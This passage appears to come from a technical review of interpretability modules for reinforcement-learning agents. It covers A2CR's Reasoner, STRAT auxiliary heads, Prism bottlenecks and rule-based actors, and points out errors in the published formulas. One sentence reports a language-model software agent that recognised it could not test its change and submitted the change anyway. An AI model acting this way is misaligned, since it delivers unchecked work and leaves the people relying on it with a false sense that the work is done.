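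Labelling a saved log after training avoids most of these problems. The thresholds can then come from the whole log, and every step keeps its label. A median threshold would make half the steps high-gain, however extreme the deaths are. A higher percentile would reserve "Breakout" for unusual steps.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Guo and colleagues also prove that, roughly, the proportion of steps given the pseudo-label "high gain" settles as training goes on if the distribution of gains and its average both settle and samples from well-separated moments are independent. The same holds for the change on the screen.

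The theorem shows that the proportions of the labels converge, but not that any label is correct. If a program assigned two labels by tossing a coin, their proportions would converge to one half each. A2CR's proportions would still converge if someone swapped the names of its four categories.

The theorem also gives the wrong limit for the proportion of high-gain labels. Its limit is F(μ), the proportion of steps with a gain at or below the average μ. But a step gets a high-gain label when its gain is at or above the average, so the limit should be 1 − F(μ). The mistake is in the proof, which sets the probability of a high-gain label equal to the share of samples at or below the average.

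For example, if 90% of steps are above average, the printed formula predicts that 10% of the labels will be high-gain. The proportions still converge under the corrected formula, because 1 − F(μ) converges whenever F(μ) does. But using the printed formula to predict the four proportions would swap those of "Breakout" and "Hovering", and those of "Self-improvement" and "Prospect".

The paper's corollary gets a limit for each of the four categories by assuming that gain and change are independent and multiplying their probabilities. The published proportions for World 3 give a rough check. The share of high-gain steps is 0.57 ("Breakout" plus "Self-improvement"), and the share of steps with a large change is 0.50 ("Breakout" plus "Prospect").

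| Category | Reported proportion | Proportion if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.35 | 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.285 |
| Self-improvement | 0.22 | 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.285 |
| Hovering | 0.28 | 0.43 × 0.50 = 0.215 |
| Prospect | 0.15 | 0.43 × 0.50 = 0.215 |

"Breakout" and "Hovering" are both more common than independence predicts. By the same calculation, "Breakout" exceeds the prediction in all eight worlds, from about half a percentage point in World 4, which could be rounding, to nearly seven points in World 2. The reward is a likely cause, since Mario earns it by moving right and the screen scrolls when he does.

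These proportions, though, come from labels that the trained Reasoner predicted during test play, while the theorem is about the pseudo-labels used to train it. The Reasoner's only input is the difference between two frames, so the gain has to be predicted from the picture. This could link gain and change in the predicted labels even if they were independent in the training data. Counting the pseudo-labels in the pool would be a direct test.

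### Other sources of labels

Labelling with a formula takes little work, but it is easy to give a category a name that implies more than the formula measures. Other sources of labels take different amounts of work and tend to produce different errors.

| Source | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A formula | Designing it | The name claims more than the formula measures |
| People who explain their own play | Many annotated actions for each game | The reason is the player's, not the agent's |
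| A vision-language model | Repeated queries, and a faster copy for use in training | It misreads objects, and repeated queries can share the mistake |
| Selection from a list of candidate concepts | A good list, and estimates of what each action is worth | It misses anything that isn't on the list |
| A vocabulary built by researchers | Many hours of reading and discussion | Annotators disagree about the finer categories |

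A simulator can also supply labels from its own record of the game, as it does for a system called STRAT.

### Asking people to explain their play

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) collected explanations from people who thought aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They then trained a network to translate the agent's state and action into the kind of sentence a player might say.

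No suitable dataset existed, so the researchers made one. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes a version of the game in which players explained each action as they made it. The researchers used these explanations to write a grammar, which generated many artificial sentences for training. This method produces a lot of training data from a small collection of human explanations, but the network can learn only the kinds of reason that the grammar includes.

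The network had two parts, like those used for translation. One part read a description of the game and the other wrote the explanation word by word. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the input also included the frog's position, latest action and remaining lives. The researchers varied the rest of the input to produce different styles of explanation. One natural choice was to show the explaining network the same part of the game that the agent needed to see to learn.

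Ehsan and colleagues scored the sentences with BLEU, which measures how closely a generated sentence matches the wording of a reference sentence, and used 0.7 as the cut-off for accuracy. A high score shows that the network imitates the reference well, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. They acknowledge this by defining rationalisation as explaining behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior".

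Guo and colleagues object that such annotations are expensive and apply to only one setting. They might still be worth the expense for choosing the categories. If many players talk about waiting for a gap in the traffic, people will probably understand "waiting for a gap" as a category. Establishing when that category applies to the agent then requires other evidence.

*LICORICE* (2024) reduces labelling effort by training agents to learn concepts from a few labelled examples. In initial experiments, a vision-language model (which takes both images and text) supplied the concepts without explicit labels in some environments.

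### Using a vision-language model

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes the human annotator altogether. Its system, iTRACE, finds readable features in the images from a game, and a decision tree then chooses actions from those features. The system produces its labels in three stages:

1. A vision-language model looks at example images and a short description of the environment, and lists the features that matter for the next action. For a skiing game, it chose the positions of the next gate, the nearest tree and the skier, plus the skier's sideways speed. The researchers asked it 50 times and took the most common answer.
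2. Another program divides each image into segments. The model labels the segments in a few examples and then writes code to extract the features from any image. The researchers again asked 50 times. They discarded code that crashed or gave the same output for every image, and picked the code whose output agreed most often with the rest.
3. They ran the chosen code on recorded play and used the results to train a small image network, which replaced the code during the agent's training.

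The small network is necessary because the code is slow. Processing 128 skiing images took 308 seconds with the code and 0.014 seconds with the network.

The voting was less reassuring than it sounds:

| Environment | Code that crashed | Same output for every image | Agreed with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 8% | 0% | 72% |
| Finding a red ball in a grid | 8% | 74% | 4% |
| Motorway driving | 0% | 90% | 4% |

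In two of the three environments, the winning "majority" was only two programs, or 4% of the 50 attempts. The paper attributes the low agreement mainly to programs that scaled relative distances differently, which is less serious than finding the wrong object. The code came from a model released in October 2024, and current models would probably fail less often.

A vote also can't remove a mistake that most of the answers share. The researchers used the model to write the code, with its randomness set to zero, so the 50 attempts were far from independent. The model made recognisable errors on the skiing examples, such as labelling the skier as decoration and a patch of noise as the skier. The final code still found the features well enough for the agent to learn, so a few bad examples don't necessarily ruin the labels.

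The small network matched the output of the generated code more than 95% of the time on most yes-or-no features, but the code itself could be wrong. If the code labelled a tree as the skier, a network that gave the same wrong label would be counted as correct. A developer should label a few hundred frames by hand and compare both the code's and the network's output with those labels.

These features describe only what is on the screen. If the model also had to label the reason for Mario's jump, that label would be a guess, much like a human player's.

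### Choosing concepts that matter for the decision

An accurate category can still be useless for understanding a decision. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) start with a long list of yes-or-no concepts and choose the ones that separate situations calling for different actions.

In their measure, the distance between two states is the largest difference in action value, Q(s, a), for any one action. If the chosen concepts give the same answers for two states, anyone who sees only the concepts can't tell those states apart. The abstraction error is the largest distance between any two such states.

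The paper illustrates this with four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in an odd-numbered position and nothing in an even-numbered one. Only one concept is allowed, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3".

With the first concept, the agent stays in odd positions and moves out of even ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 10 from an odd start and 9 from an even start, or 9.5 on average. Positions 1 and 3 have identical action values, and so do 2 and 4, so the abstraction error is 0.

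With "divisible by 3", the agent can recognise position 3 but can't tell 1, 2 and 4 apart. Its best policy is to move right until it reaches 3 and then stay there. If it starts in position 1, it leaves even though it could have earned 1 at every step by staying. The average return is about 9.1. Staying is worth 10 in position 1 and 8.1 in position 2, so the abstraction error is 1.9.

Raman and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the abstraction error. This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the ring, it allows a loss of 380, although no policy can achieve a return above 10. The bound is informative when the error is zero or very small, but the experiments are better evidence for larger errors.

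In a test across five environments, one algorithm chose a quarter of the candidate concepts in each. When the agent received the true value of every concept, the chosen set beat every alternative method in four environments. The gain over the best alternative was 5% in a boxing game, 28% in a grid world, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing and 159% in pole balancing. The algorithm did poorly in the fifth environment, Pong.

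The agents in these tests had to choose actions from the concepts alone, so missing or inaccurate concepts directly reduced their reward. In pole balancing, having only two concepts limited the agent to 38 points out of 100, and concept detectors that were 85% accurate limited it to 43. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, it scored 77.

For bird photographs, the algorithm picked the same 112 of 312 attributes that people had previously chosen by hand. A much simpler method, picking the attributes that varied most, chose the same 112, which weakens this result as evidence for the algorithm.

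The algorithm needs a value for each action, which A2C's critic doesn't provide. If the game can save and restore its state, a developer can try each of Mario's twelve actions from the same point and add the reward to the critic's discounted value estimate for the next state. Raman and colleagues show that an error of up to δ in the action values adds at most 4δ to the abstraction error, so rough estimates may be enough. However, the algorithm can select only concepts that someone has already listed.

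### A shared vocabulary for language-model agents

A language-model agent can spend hours fixing software or searching the web. It does far more kinds of things than a game-playing agent, which has only a few buttons to press, and it leaves a long written record. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary for these records called Act-ONOMY. Its 10 actions are grounding (exchanging information with the outside world), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. These are divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories.

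The researchers started with categories from an existing theory of language agents and revised them against 565 descriptions of behaviour from 20 research papers. A language model suggested a category for each description, and six of the researchers accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded the suggestions, which took them more than 54 hours in total. They needed no new top-level action for 116 descriptions from seven other papers, but they kept finding new leaf categories when they moved to a larger collection of 211 papers.

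Writing down the boundaries between categories greatly improved agreement between labellers. Two researchers separately labelled 15 descriptions, and their agreement on the actions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then spent about an hour and a half discussing the unclear cases and writing rules for them. Their agreement on 20 new descriptions was 0.87. The samples are small, but the step is quick and any developer can copy it.

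Labelling records of real agents was harder, especially at the finer levels:

| Level | Number of categories | Two people agreed | A person and a model agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 86% | 72–83% |
| Sub-action | 46 | 48% | 61–69% |
| Leaf | 120 | 30% | 31–36% |

Three language models agreed with each other on the leaf categories much more than two people did, with a kappa of about 0.65 to 0.68 compared with 0.27. The models and the people labelled different passages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a label is right, because the models may share the same biases.

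The finest categories may also yield the most useful findings. In one record, a software agent acknowledged that it should test its change, found that it couldn't, and submitted the change anyway. Leaf labels marked each of these steps. The researchers found an agent recognising such a limit and submitting anyway in 4 of 16 failed attempts and 1 of 16 successful ones. These are too few cases to establish a link with failure, and the count depends on labels that people often disagree about.

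Gao and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in that research papers tend to describe what an agent is designed to do. A paper may say that its agent "reflects" when the record contains only a paragraph the agent wrote about its previous step.

### Testing a set of categories

Before training a module on a set of categories, a developer can test the set for four properties, using a few hundred steps of recorded play.

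Coverage is the share of behaviour that fits some category. Measuring it is only useful if the labels include a "none of these" option, which A2CR lacks. If a formula produces the labels, the developer could add this option by leaving a step unlabelled when its gain or change is close to the threshold. For human annotators, the developer only needs to include the option on the form. If annotators use it often, looking at those steps is a good way to find missing categories.

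A set of categories can cover everything and still give little information if most steps fall into one category. In World 1, always answering "Breakout" would match the Reasoner on 81% of steps. The size of the largest category is therefore worth reporting alongside coverage.

Distinctness means that people can tell the categories apart. To test it, two people label the same clips separately, using written definitions, and compare their answers. If they often confuse two categories, the developer can write a clearer rule or merge the categories. A2CR produces its labels with a formula, which always gives the same label to the same input, so the useful comparison is between the formula's labels and those of people who have read the descriptions of the four categories. A person who expects "Breakout" to mean a milestone will probably disagree with the formula's labels most of the time in World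 1.

To test whether the labels are stable, the developer can relabel a fixed set of steps at intervals during training. With A2CR's moving thresholds, some labels will change even though the steps haven't. Repeating the test with fixed thresholds shows how much of the change comes from the critic. Summaries need a similar test on separate samples of play. Gao and colleagues compared the mix of actions in separate sets of 25 records, using a distance that is zero for identical mixes. Two sets from the same agent typically differed by 0.06 to 0.07, and sets from different agents by 0.15 to 0.24. The mix of actions was therefore stable enough to distinguish those agents on those tasks, even though many individual labels were uncertain.

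Relevance to the decision is the hardest property to test, because the test requires action values. The developer can take pairs of steps with the same label, restore the game to the start of each step, and compare the value of each action. For example, "hovering" could cover both Mario waiting for an enemy to pass, when he should keep waiting, and Mario stuck against a pipe, when he should jump. If many pairs differ this much, the category groups situations that call for different actions, and the developer should split it.

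## Connecting the module to the agent and training it

Once the categories and their labels exist, the developer must decide how to connect the module to the agent's networks. A separate network takes input from the agent and sends nothing back. A shared head is a small output network that reads the agent's internal representation and also helps train that representation. In a bottleneck design, the agent computes its action from the label. These designs differ in the resources they need, how much they change the agent, and whether the agent uses the labels.

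### A separate network

A2CR leaves the actor and critic as they are in A2C. Three convolutional layers process the recent frames, and the actor and the critic each add two further layers of their own. The Reasoner copies the design of the convolutional layers but has its own weights, and it ends in three further layers and four output scores, one for each category. Guo and colleagues train everything in one loop:

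1. Sixteen copies of the agent play the game, and their experience updates the actor and the critic in the usual way.
2. Four more copies, the collectors, play their own games. They choose actions with the actor's current weights but never update them.
3. For each collector step, a program records the frames, the reward and the critic's estimates before and after, and computes the pseudo-label from them.
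4. The step goes into the pool of 1,000, where it replaces the oldest one.
5. The Reasoner receives the difference between the two frames and learns to predict the pseudo-label. Its loss changes only its own weights.

After training, the Reasoner labels the agent's own play, again from frame differences alone.

The agent finished six of the eight maps, failing World 2 and narrowly failing World 8. These results can't be attributed to the Reasoner, because it sends no gradient to the actor or the critic.

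The collectors double the amount of play, though. Guo and colleagues list 20 million training frames for the agent and another 20 million for the Reasoner. They use separate collectors to avoid interfering with the agent's training, but copying steps the agent has already played wouldn't interfere either. A2C already has the reward and both value estimates for each of those steps, because it needs them for the TD error. A developer who labels the agent's own steps would need extra computation only to measure the change on the screen and train the Reasoner.

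To save computation, Guo and colleagues also suggest the option of starting the Reasoner only after four fifths of the agent's training. Early pseudo-labels depend on a critic that hasn't learned much, so training on them wastes computation. But starting late leaves no labels for most of the agent's training, which gives up the main advantage of training the network alongside the agent rather than later from a saved log.

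### Why use a network when there is a formula?

One reason to train the Reasoner to imitate the formula's labels is that it can label a step from the screen. The formula needs the reward, the critic and a pool of recent steps, and someone running a finished agent may have only the actor and the screen.

Another reason is that a network can produce a saliency map for each category. Guo and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a method that finds which regions of a convolutional layer's output would most increase a chosen score. It can highlight the parts of a frame that count towards "Breakout", then produce another map of the same frame for "Hovering". Grad-CAM can't be applied directly to the formula's labels because the thresholds have no useful gradient.

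If the reward and the critic are available, the formula is the better source of labels, because the Reasoner can only approximate it. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the two agree, so it is unclear how close the approximation is. The frame difference also leaves out anything that stays in the same place on the screen, so running along flat ground could look much the same whether or not a pit lies ahead. The critic may rate the two situations very differently, but the Reasoner would have to give them similar labels. Feeding the Reasoner both frames instead of their difference would keep that information, but would make the first layer slightly larger.

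The network only has to predict half of the label, the gain. The other half, the amount of change on the screen, depends only on the two frames, so a program can compute it at run time and compare it with a fixed threshold. A developer who doesn't need saliency maps could replace the four outputs with a single one for "high gain" and would have a simpler network to train and check.

### Errors to avoid when implementing A2CR

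The sign error in the printed update formulas affects the critic as well as the actor. If the critic's estimate is 10 and the target is 14.8, the printed formula lowers the estimate. Both formulas would be right if the TD error were the estimate minus the target, so the mistake probably comes from mixing two conventions. The algorithm listing has the correct losses, but it doesn't mention that the program must treat the TD error in the actor loss as a fixed number. Otherwise, minimising the actor loss also raises the critic's estimate of the current state, whether or not it was too low.

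The printed loss for the Reasoner has a more serious fault. It is

loss = −Σ y_j · log σ(z_j)

where z_j is the network's score for category j, y_j is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. Because y_j is 0 for every wrong category, the scores for those categories never enter the loss. The network could get a loss close to zero by giving every category a high score.

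Guo and colleagues call the loss binary cross-entropy, and the full version of that has a second term, which penalises high scores for wrong categories:

loss = −Σ [ y_j · log σ(z_j) + (1 − y_j) · log(1 − σ(z_j)) ]

The difference is large when the network gives all four categories a score of 5:

| Scores, with the correct category first | Printed loss | Full binary cross-entropy | Softmax cross-entropy |
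|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.007 | 15.03 | 1.39 |
| 5, −5, −5, −5 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

The printed loss does not distinguish a useless network from an excellent one. Softmax cross-entropy, in the last column, first converts the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It suits A2CR better than either binary version because each step has exactly one correct category. The listing specifies "cross entropy with logits", which standard libraries implement correctly, so the mistake may be only in the printed loss.

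The paper also describes a pool that stores each step's gain, change and label but not its frame difference. The Reasoner can't learn from the pool without that input, so a developer has to store it too. Storing the frame differences for 1,000 steps, with three greyscale images each, takes about 21 megabytes.

### A shared head

A developer willing to change the agent can attach the module to the agent's own layers. *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) does this with STRAT, in which the agent must predict a short description of its situation while it learns to act.

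The agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid and sees only a five-by-five area. It must achieve a goal it isn't told, such as standing next to a particular object. Sometimes it must first make that object by bringing others together, under rules that are also hidden. It gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. For example, success after 100 of the 243 allowed steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 100/243, or about 0.63.

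A transformer (a network that can look back over earlier steps) turns the agent's history into a list of numbers. The actor, the critic and the STRAT head all read this list. The head fills in a description with five lines:

| Line | Example of its content | Source of the training label |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Row 3, column 5, facing north | The simulator |
| Goal | Near the purple square | The task's hidden rules |
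| Subgoal | The next object to pick up | A plan worked out backwards from the goal |
| Last action | Moved forward, which brought the agent "closer" | The action taken and the change in the critic's estimate |
| Inventory | Carrying a red ball | The simulator |

The description has 90 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 102 words and numbers. Only 24 of the tokens vary, and the other 66 are fixed wording. A head that got only the fixed wording right would still be 73% accurate, so anyone judging such a module should ask for its accuracy on the varying tokens.

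The program sets the progress label to "closer" if the critic's estimate of future reward rose by more than 0.00001, "farther" if it fell by more than that, and "same" otherwise. The label can therefore be "closer" even when the agent has not moved nearer to anything. Ordinary fluctuations in a neural network will often exceed this threshold, so "same" is probably rare except where the critic's estimates barely move.

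Nasir and colleagues train the agent with PPO, an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They add the head's loss to the usual ones:

total loss = policy loss + 0.5 × value loss − 0.05 × entropy + 1.0 × description loss

The description loss is the average cross-entropy over all 90 tokens. Suppose the head has learned the fixed wording perfectly but is guessing among four equally likely words in each of the 24 varying places. Each guess has a cross-entropy of log 4, or 1.39, but the average is only 1.39 × 24/90 = 0.37. Including the fixed words makes the average almost four times smaller, so leaving them out would have much the same effect as putting a larger weight on the description loss.

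The gradient of the description loss flows back through the transformer, which is how the head changes the agent. The actor's output layers get no direct signal from this loss, but their inputs now have to carry information about position, goals and inventory as well as reward.

### What the shared head did for learning

Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with the same PPO agent without the head. They used 60 tasks, 15 from each of four families, and trained each agent from 10 random starting points for 10 million steps.

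| Task family | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | Reach or hold an object that is already there | Both agents solved the tasks equally well |
| Go-hold | Make the object first, by walking and picking things up | STRAT did better on all 15 |
| Beside | Make an object and put it beside another | STRAT did better on 40%; neither agent solved the rest |
| Align | Line objects up as one of the earlier steps | Neither agent solved the tasks |

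In total, the head helped on 21 of 60 tasks, fewer than the "most of the tasks" claimed in the paper's introduction. The result for the second family is still strong, since the plain agent learned almost nothing on some of those tasks.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the labels being readable, because the head was also trained on facts the agent couldn't observe. These included the agent's exact position and the hidden goal, and the plain agent was trained without them. A fairer test of readability would be to train another head on the same facts in a form people can't read.

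In ablations that removed parts of the description, position appeared to matter most. In one Go-hold task, the agent did badly if the description contained only the goal and subgoal, or everything except position. It did well with only position and the last action, and with everything except the last action. In another task, the two versions that did well here had a higher average than the full description. Replacing the critic-based progress label with a measured distance made little difference and sometimes helped. These tests covered only a few tasks, but a developer could reasonably start with position and add other lines only if they help.

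Perhaps the goal line performed poorly because it was constant. Nasir and colleagues report a separate score for each task, which suggests that each agent trained on one task with one goal. If so, the head could memorise the goal, and the shared layers would learn nothing from predicting it.

They also saved each agent at 40 points during training and tested how easily a small classifier could read facts from its internal numbers. Over training, it became steadily easier to tell from the STRAT agent's numbers whether the target was in view, but not from the plain agent's. The same was true of the stage of the plan, although the stage was harder to read from a STRAT agent trained without the goal lines than from plain PPO.

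The head has to compute 90 sets of word probabilities for each description, and training it requires a simulator that knows the true state. Nasir and colleagues are therefore too generous in saying that the predicted text requires nothing extra. They are also too generous in describing it as an account of what the agent believes. The text shows what can be predicted from the shared numbers, which may include things the actor ignores. The actor doesn't read the head's output either, so changing the predicted goal from a purple square to a green one wouldn't change what the agent does.

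### Why predicting explanations can help

STRAT builds on an earlier result about agents that learn from explanations. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) put agents in a room with four objects and rewarded them for choosing the one that was unique in some way, such as being the only green object. This is difficult to learn from reward alone because the other features appear in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four objects to find out which feature matters.

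During training, the environment supplied a sentence describing the relevant properties of each object the agent faced. After the agent chose, the environment supplied another sentence explaining why the choice was right or wrong. A head on the agent's memory learned to predict these sentences. Agents with this head solved the task more than 90% of the time in both a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional world. Agents without it performed near chance in the three-dimensional world.

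Several of the follow-up tests bear directly on how to build a module:

- Giving the agent the explanations as input didn't help. It could ignore an input, but it couldn't reduce the prediction loss without learning something about the explanation.
- Sentences that related to what the agent was doing helped much more than sentences about other objects in the room. Sentences drawn from unrelated rooms didn't help at all.
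- Learning to reconstruct the whole image was no substitute, even though an image contains more information than a sentence.
- The agents learned to predict the sentences well before they learned the task, which fits the idea that the sentences taught them something the task needed.

By this standard, A2CR's four categories seem poorly suited to a shared head. The gain half of each label comes from the reward and the critic, which already train the agent, and the change half measures how much the picture changed. A Mario agent would probably learn more from labels such as "enemy within two steps", though nobody seems to have tested this.

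Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows how much a head can change the agent. In training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could earn the reward by using any of these features. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. When the training explanations mentioned only one of the features, agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whichever it was, although the reward was the same in every case. There were only three training runs per condition, but the effect was large.

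The same sort of ambiguity made the CoinRun agent run to the wall instead of the coin. A shared head trained to mention the coin might have produced an agent that pursued the coin. That would be useful to someone who wants to influence what an agent learns, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know what the agent would have learned without the head, because the head has changed the agent.

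A developer can avoid the problem by blocking the head's gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The head then uses the agent's internal activations without affecting them. Training the head this way can't help the agent learn, but it works on an agent that has already been trained, and it gives the head far more information than the Reasoner's frame differences do.

### When extra heads hurt

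Extra heads can also make an agent worse. *Interpretable by Design* describes an agent with a separate module for each type of question, such as which squares it can reach within a given number of steps, how far away a place is, and which of two goals is closer or more valuable. The agent treats choosing an action as another type of question. The network takes the state and the question, picks out the features of the state that matter for that question, and sends the result to the matching module. For instance, the module for reachable squares outputs a map, and the one for routes outputs a sequence.

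The training loss is the sum of the agent's TD loss, a loss for each type of question, and a penalty for contradictory answers, such as saying that a square is reachable within five steps and also that it is eight steps away. The program divides each question loss by its recent average so that types with larger losses don't dominate. The correct answers come from the environment's rules, which is practical only because the tests used small grid worlds without randomness.

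| Training | Accuracy on reachable squares | Accuracy on comparisons | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Accuracy on reachable squares is the number of squares in both the predicted and true sets, divided by the number in either set. Adding the questions lowered the return from 0.89 to 0.82, about 8%. The extra signal helped in the STRAT tasks because the agent learned too little from reward alone. Here the agent learned well from reward, and training on the questions seems to have interfered with that learning in the layers they share. A developer should therefore always train a copy of the agent without the head for comparison.

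The agent in the middle row, trained only on questions, described its surroundings almost perfectly but acted badly. Poor play is expected from an agent that never learned from reward, but the result shows that a module can answer accurately about the world while the policy makes no use of that knowledge. These questions also have the same right answers for every agent in the grid, so they are useful for testing what a network has stored but help little in explaining why an agent took a particular action.

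After training, the modules' confidence scores are adjusted to match how often the modules are right, and the system gives no answer when its confidence is low. When it answered 80% of the questions, 95% of its answers were right. This method would improve almost any labelling module. The Reasoner could use it to leave doubtful steps unlabelled.

### A bottleneck

Neither a separate network nor a shared head gives the agent any reason to act in line with its labels. A bottleneck does, because the policy sees nothing except the label. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, built one for the board game Go on a small seven-by-seven board, in three stages:

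1. Train an ordinary agent, then freeze its encoder, which is the part of the network that turns a board position into 128 numbers.
2. Collect these numbers from many games and sort them into 64 clusters with K-means, a method that places 64 centres so that each point lies near one of them. Each cluster counts as a concept.
3. Train a new policy whose only input is the number of the concept nearest to the current position.

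Suppose the encoder produced two numbers instead of 128, and gave (3, 1) for some position. If one centre is at (2, 1) and another at (6, 4), the distances are 1 and about 4.2, so the position is assigned to the first concept. The policy looks up a list of 64 numbers for that concept and computes a probability for each of the 50 possible moves.

The policy can't distinguish between two positions with the same concept, so it has only 64 ways of responding, apart from avoiding illegal moves. Like A2CR, it has no "none of these" option, because even a very odd position is assigned to its nearest centre. The distance to that centre could serve as a warning that the concept fits badly.

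The clusters also have no names. "Concept 16" means nothing until a person looks at the positions in it and finds something they share, and they may share nothing simple. Pravetz leaves describing the concepts in words to future work, so Prism still lacks the step that would make it a labelling module. The cluster numbers don't carry over to another run either. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different random seeds, the clusters overlapped a good deal but many positions changed groups, so anyone who names the concepts has to keep using the same clustering.

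### What the bottleneck costs

In Go, Pravetz found no measurable loss of performance. The agents played GnuGo, a standard Go program:

| Original agent | Wins without the bottleneck | Wins with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| DQN, which learns a value for each move | 54.5% | 64.1% |

The apparent improvement for DQN is probably an artefact, because the original agent made occasional random moves during the test and the bottleneck policy didn't. Pravetz hasn't confirmed this explanation by turning the random moves off.

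The result for PPO is weaker than it looks, because GnuGo was easy to exploit on such a small board. A third agent learned by imitating GnuGo, and its encoder assigned every position it met in play to the same concept. Its bottleneck policy therefore received no information about the board, yet it still won 98% of its games. So a score of 99% doesn't show that 64 concepts preserve the information a good player needs. Pravetz discloses this weakness but draws a more favourable conclusion than it allows about how much the bottleneck reduces performance.

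The result was much clearer in Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. With the bottleneck, the PPO agent's score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the same as random play, and the DQN agent's fell from 9.8 to 0.5. Pravetz's explanation is that the right move depends on where the ball is heading. Two moments can look alike and fall into the same cluster even though the paddle should move left in one and right in the other.

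Super Mario Bros. is probably closer to Breakout than to Go in this respect, since the timing of a jump depends on small differences in position and speed. More clusters might help, but they would also be harder to name. Raman and colleagues found a similar problem with concepts that people define in advance. In their pole-balancing tests, agents that had to act on too few concepts, or on inaccurate ones, lost much of their reward.

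A bottleneck can be added to an existing agent. Prism, for example, keeps the trained encoder but replaces the policy. The concepts therefore apply to the new policy's decisions, and the original agent may have chosen the same moves for other reasons.

### An actor made of rules

If the action has to depend on something readable, the developer can also make the whole actor readable and omit the labelling module. In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train such an agent within A2C, with a set of rules as the actor and a neural network as the critic. This division is sensible because only the actor chooses actions, and the critic isn't needed after training. They report that the agent matched or beat representative methods in seven environments.

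The same group had already used such rules in a different kind of agent. In that version, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, built on Q-learning, each action has its own list of IF-THEN rules. Every rule whose condition holds adds its weight to the action's score, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. Take a cart that has to balance a pole, with these made-up rules for pushing right:

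- IF the pole leans right, add 2.
- IF the pole is also falling to the right, add 1.5.
- IF the cart is near the right-hand edge, subtract 1.

If all three conditions hold, pushing right scores 2.5. If pushing left scores 0.5, the agent pushes right, and we can see from the rules that the lean and fall conditions together outweighed the edge condition.

To keep the lists short, the training program repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, recalculates the other weights, and adds the new rule that best corrects the remaining error. It stops when a replacement no longer helps or after a set number of attempts.

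In a related approach, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025, *Neural DNF-MT*) train a network with actor-critic methods and then translate it into a logic program. A person can edit the program and put the result back into the network, so correcting the explanation also corrects the agent.

Rules like these are only as readable as their inputs. "The pole leans right" is easy to follow, but a rule about the brightness of pixel 3,041 would be hard to interpret, so a Mario agent would first need a way to extract positions and objects from the screen. Rules also give the conditions for an action but not its purpose. "IF a pit is near, jump" fully specifies when the agent jumps, but the reader still has to work out that the agent is trying to get across.

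### Choosing a design

If the agent must not change, a separate network trained on the agent's own steps needs the fewest resources. A head whose gradient is blocked from reaching the agent is the alternative if the developer can read the agent's activations. A shared head makes most sense when reward is rare and a simulator can supply true labels. A bottleneck or a set of rules is worth its risks when people need to correct the agent through its labels. The developer should then test early whether the labels carry enough information for the agent to play well.

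| Design | Effect on the agent's learning | Does editing a label change the action? | Data needed | Does it fit an agent already trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network (A2CR) | None | No | Frames, plus rewards and the critic's estimates for the pseudo-labels | Yes |
| Shared head (STRAT) | Helped on 21 of 60 tasks; may change what the agent goes for | No | A true label for every training step, usually from a simulator | Only with the gradient blocked |
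| Modules for separate questions | Return fell from 0.89 to 0.82 | No | Correct answers computed from the environment's rules | Not in this form, because the modules train with the agent |
| Bottleneck (Prism) | Trains a new policy; no measured loss in Go, collapse in Breakout | It can | Saved internal states, more play for the new policy, and a person to name the clusters | It keeps the encoder but replaces the policy |
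| Actor made of rules | Replaces the neural actor; matched other methods in seven environments | There are no labels, but editing a rule can | Inputs that people can read | No |

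## Checking that the labels are true of the agent

A labelling module can fail to reproduce its training labels, or it can reproduce them perfectly even though they have little to do with what drives the agent. Guo and colleagues report no accuracy for the Reasoner on play it wasn't trained on, and no test of whether its labels reflect the actor's reasons, so the "Breakout" label on Mario's jump could be wrong in either way.

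### Reproducing the training labels

Measuring accuracy is fairly easy. The developer sets aside some whole episodes, computes their pseudo-labels with fixed thresholds, and counts how often the module's labels match. The episodes must be whole because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if one is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the module can score well from memory.

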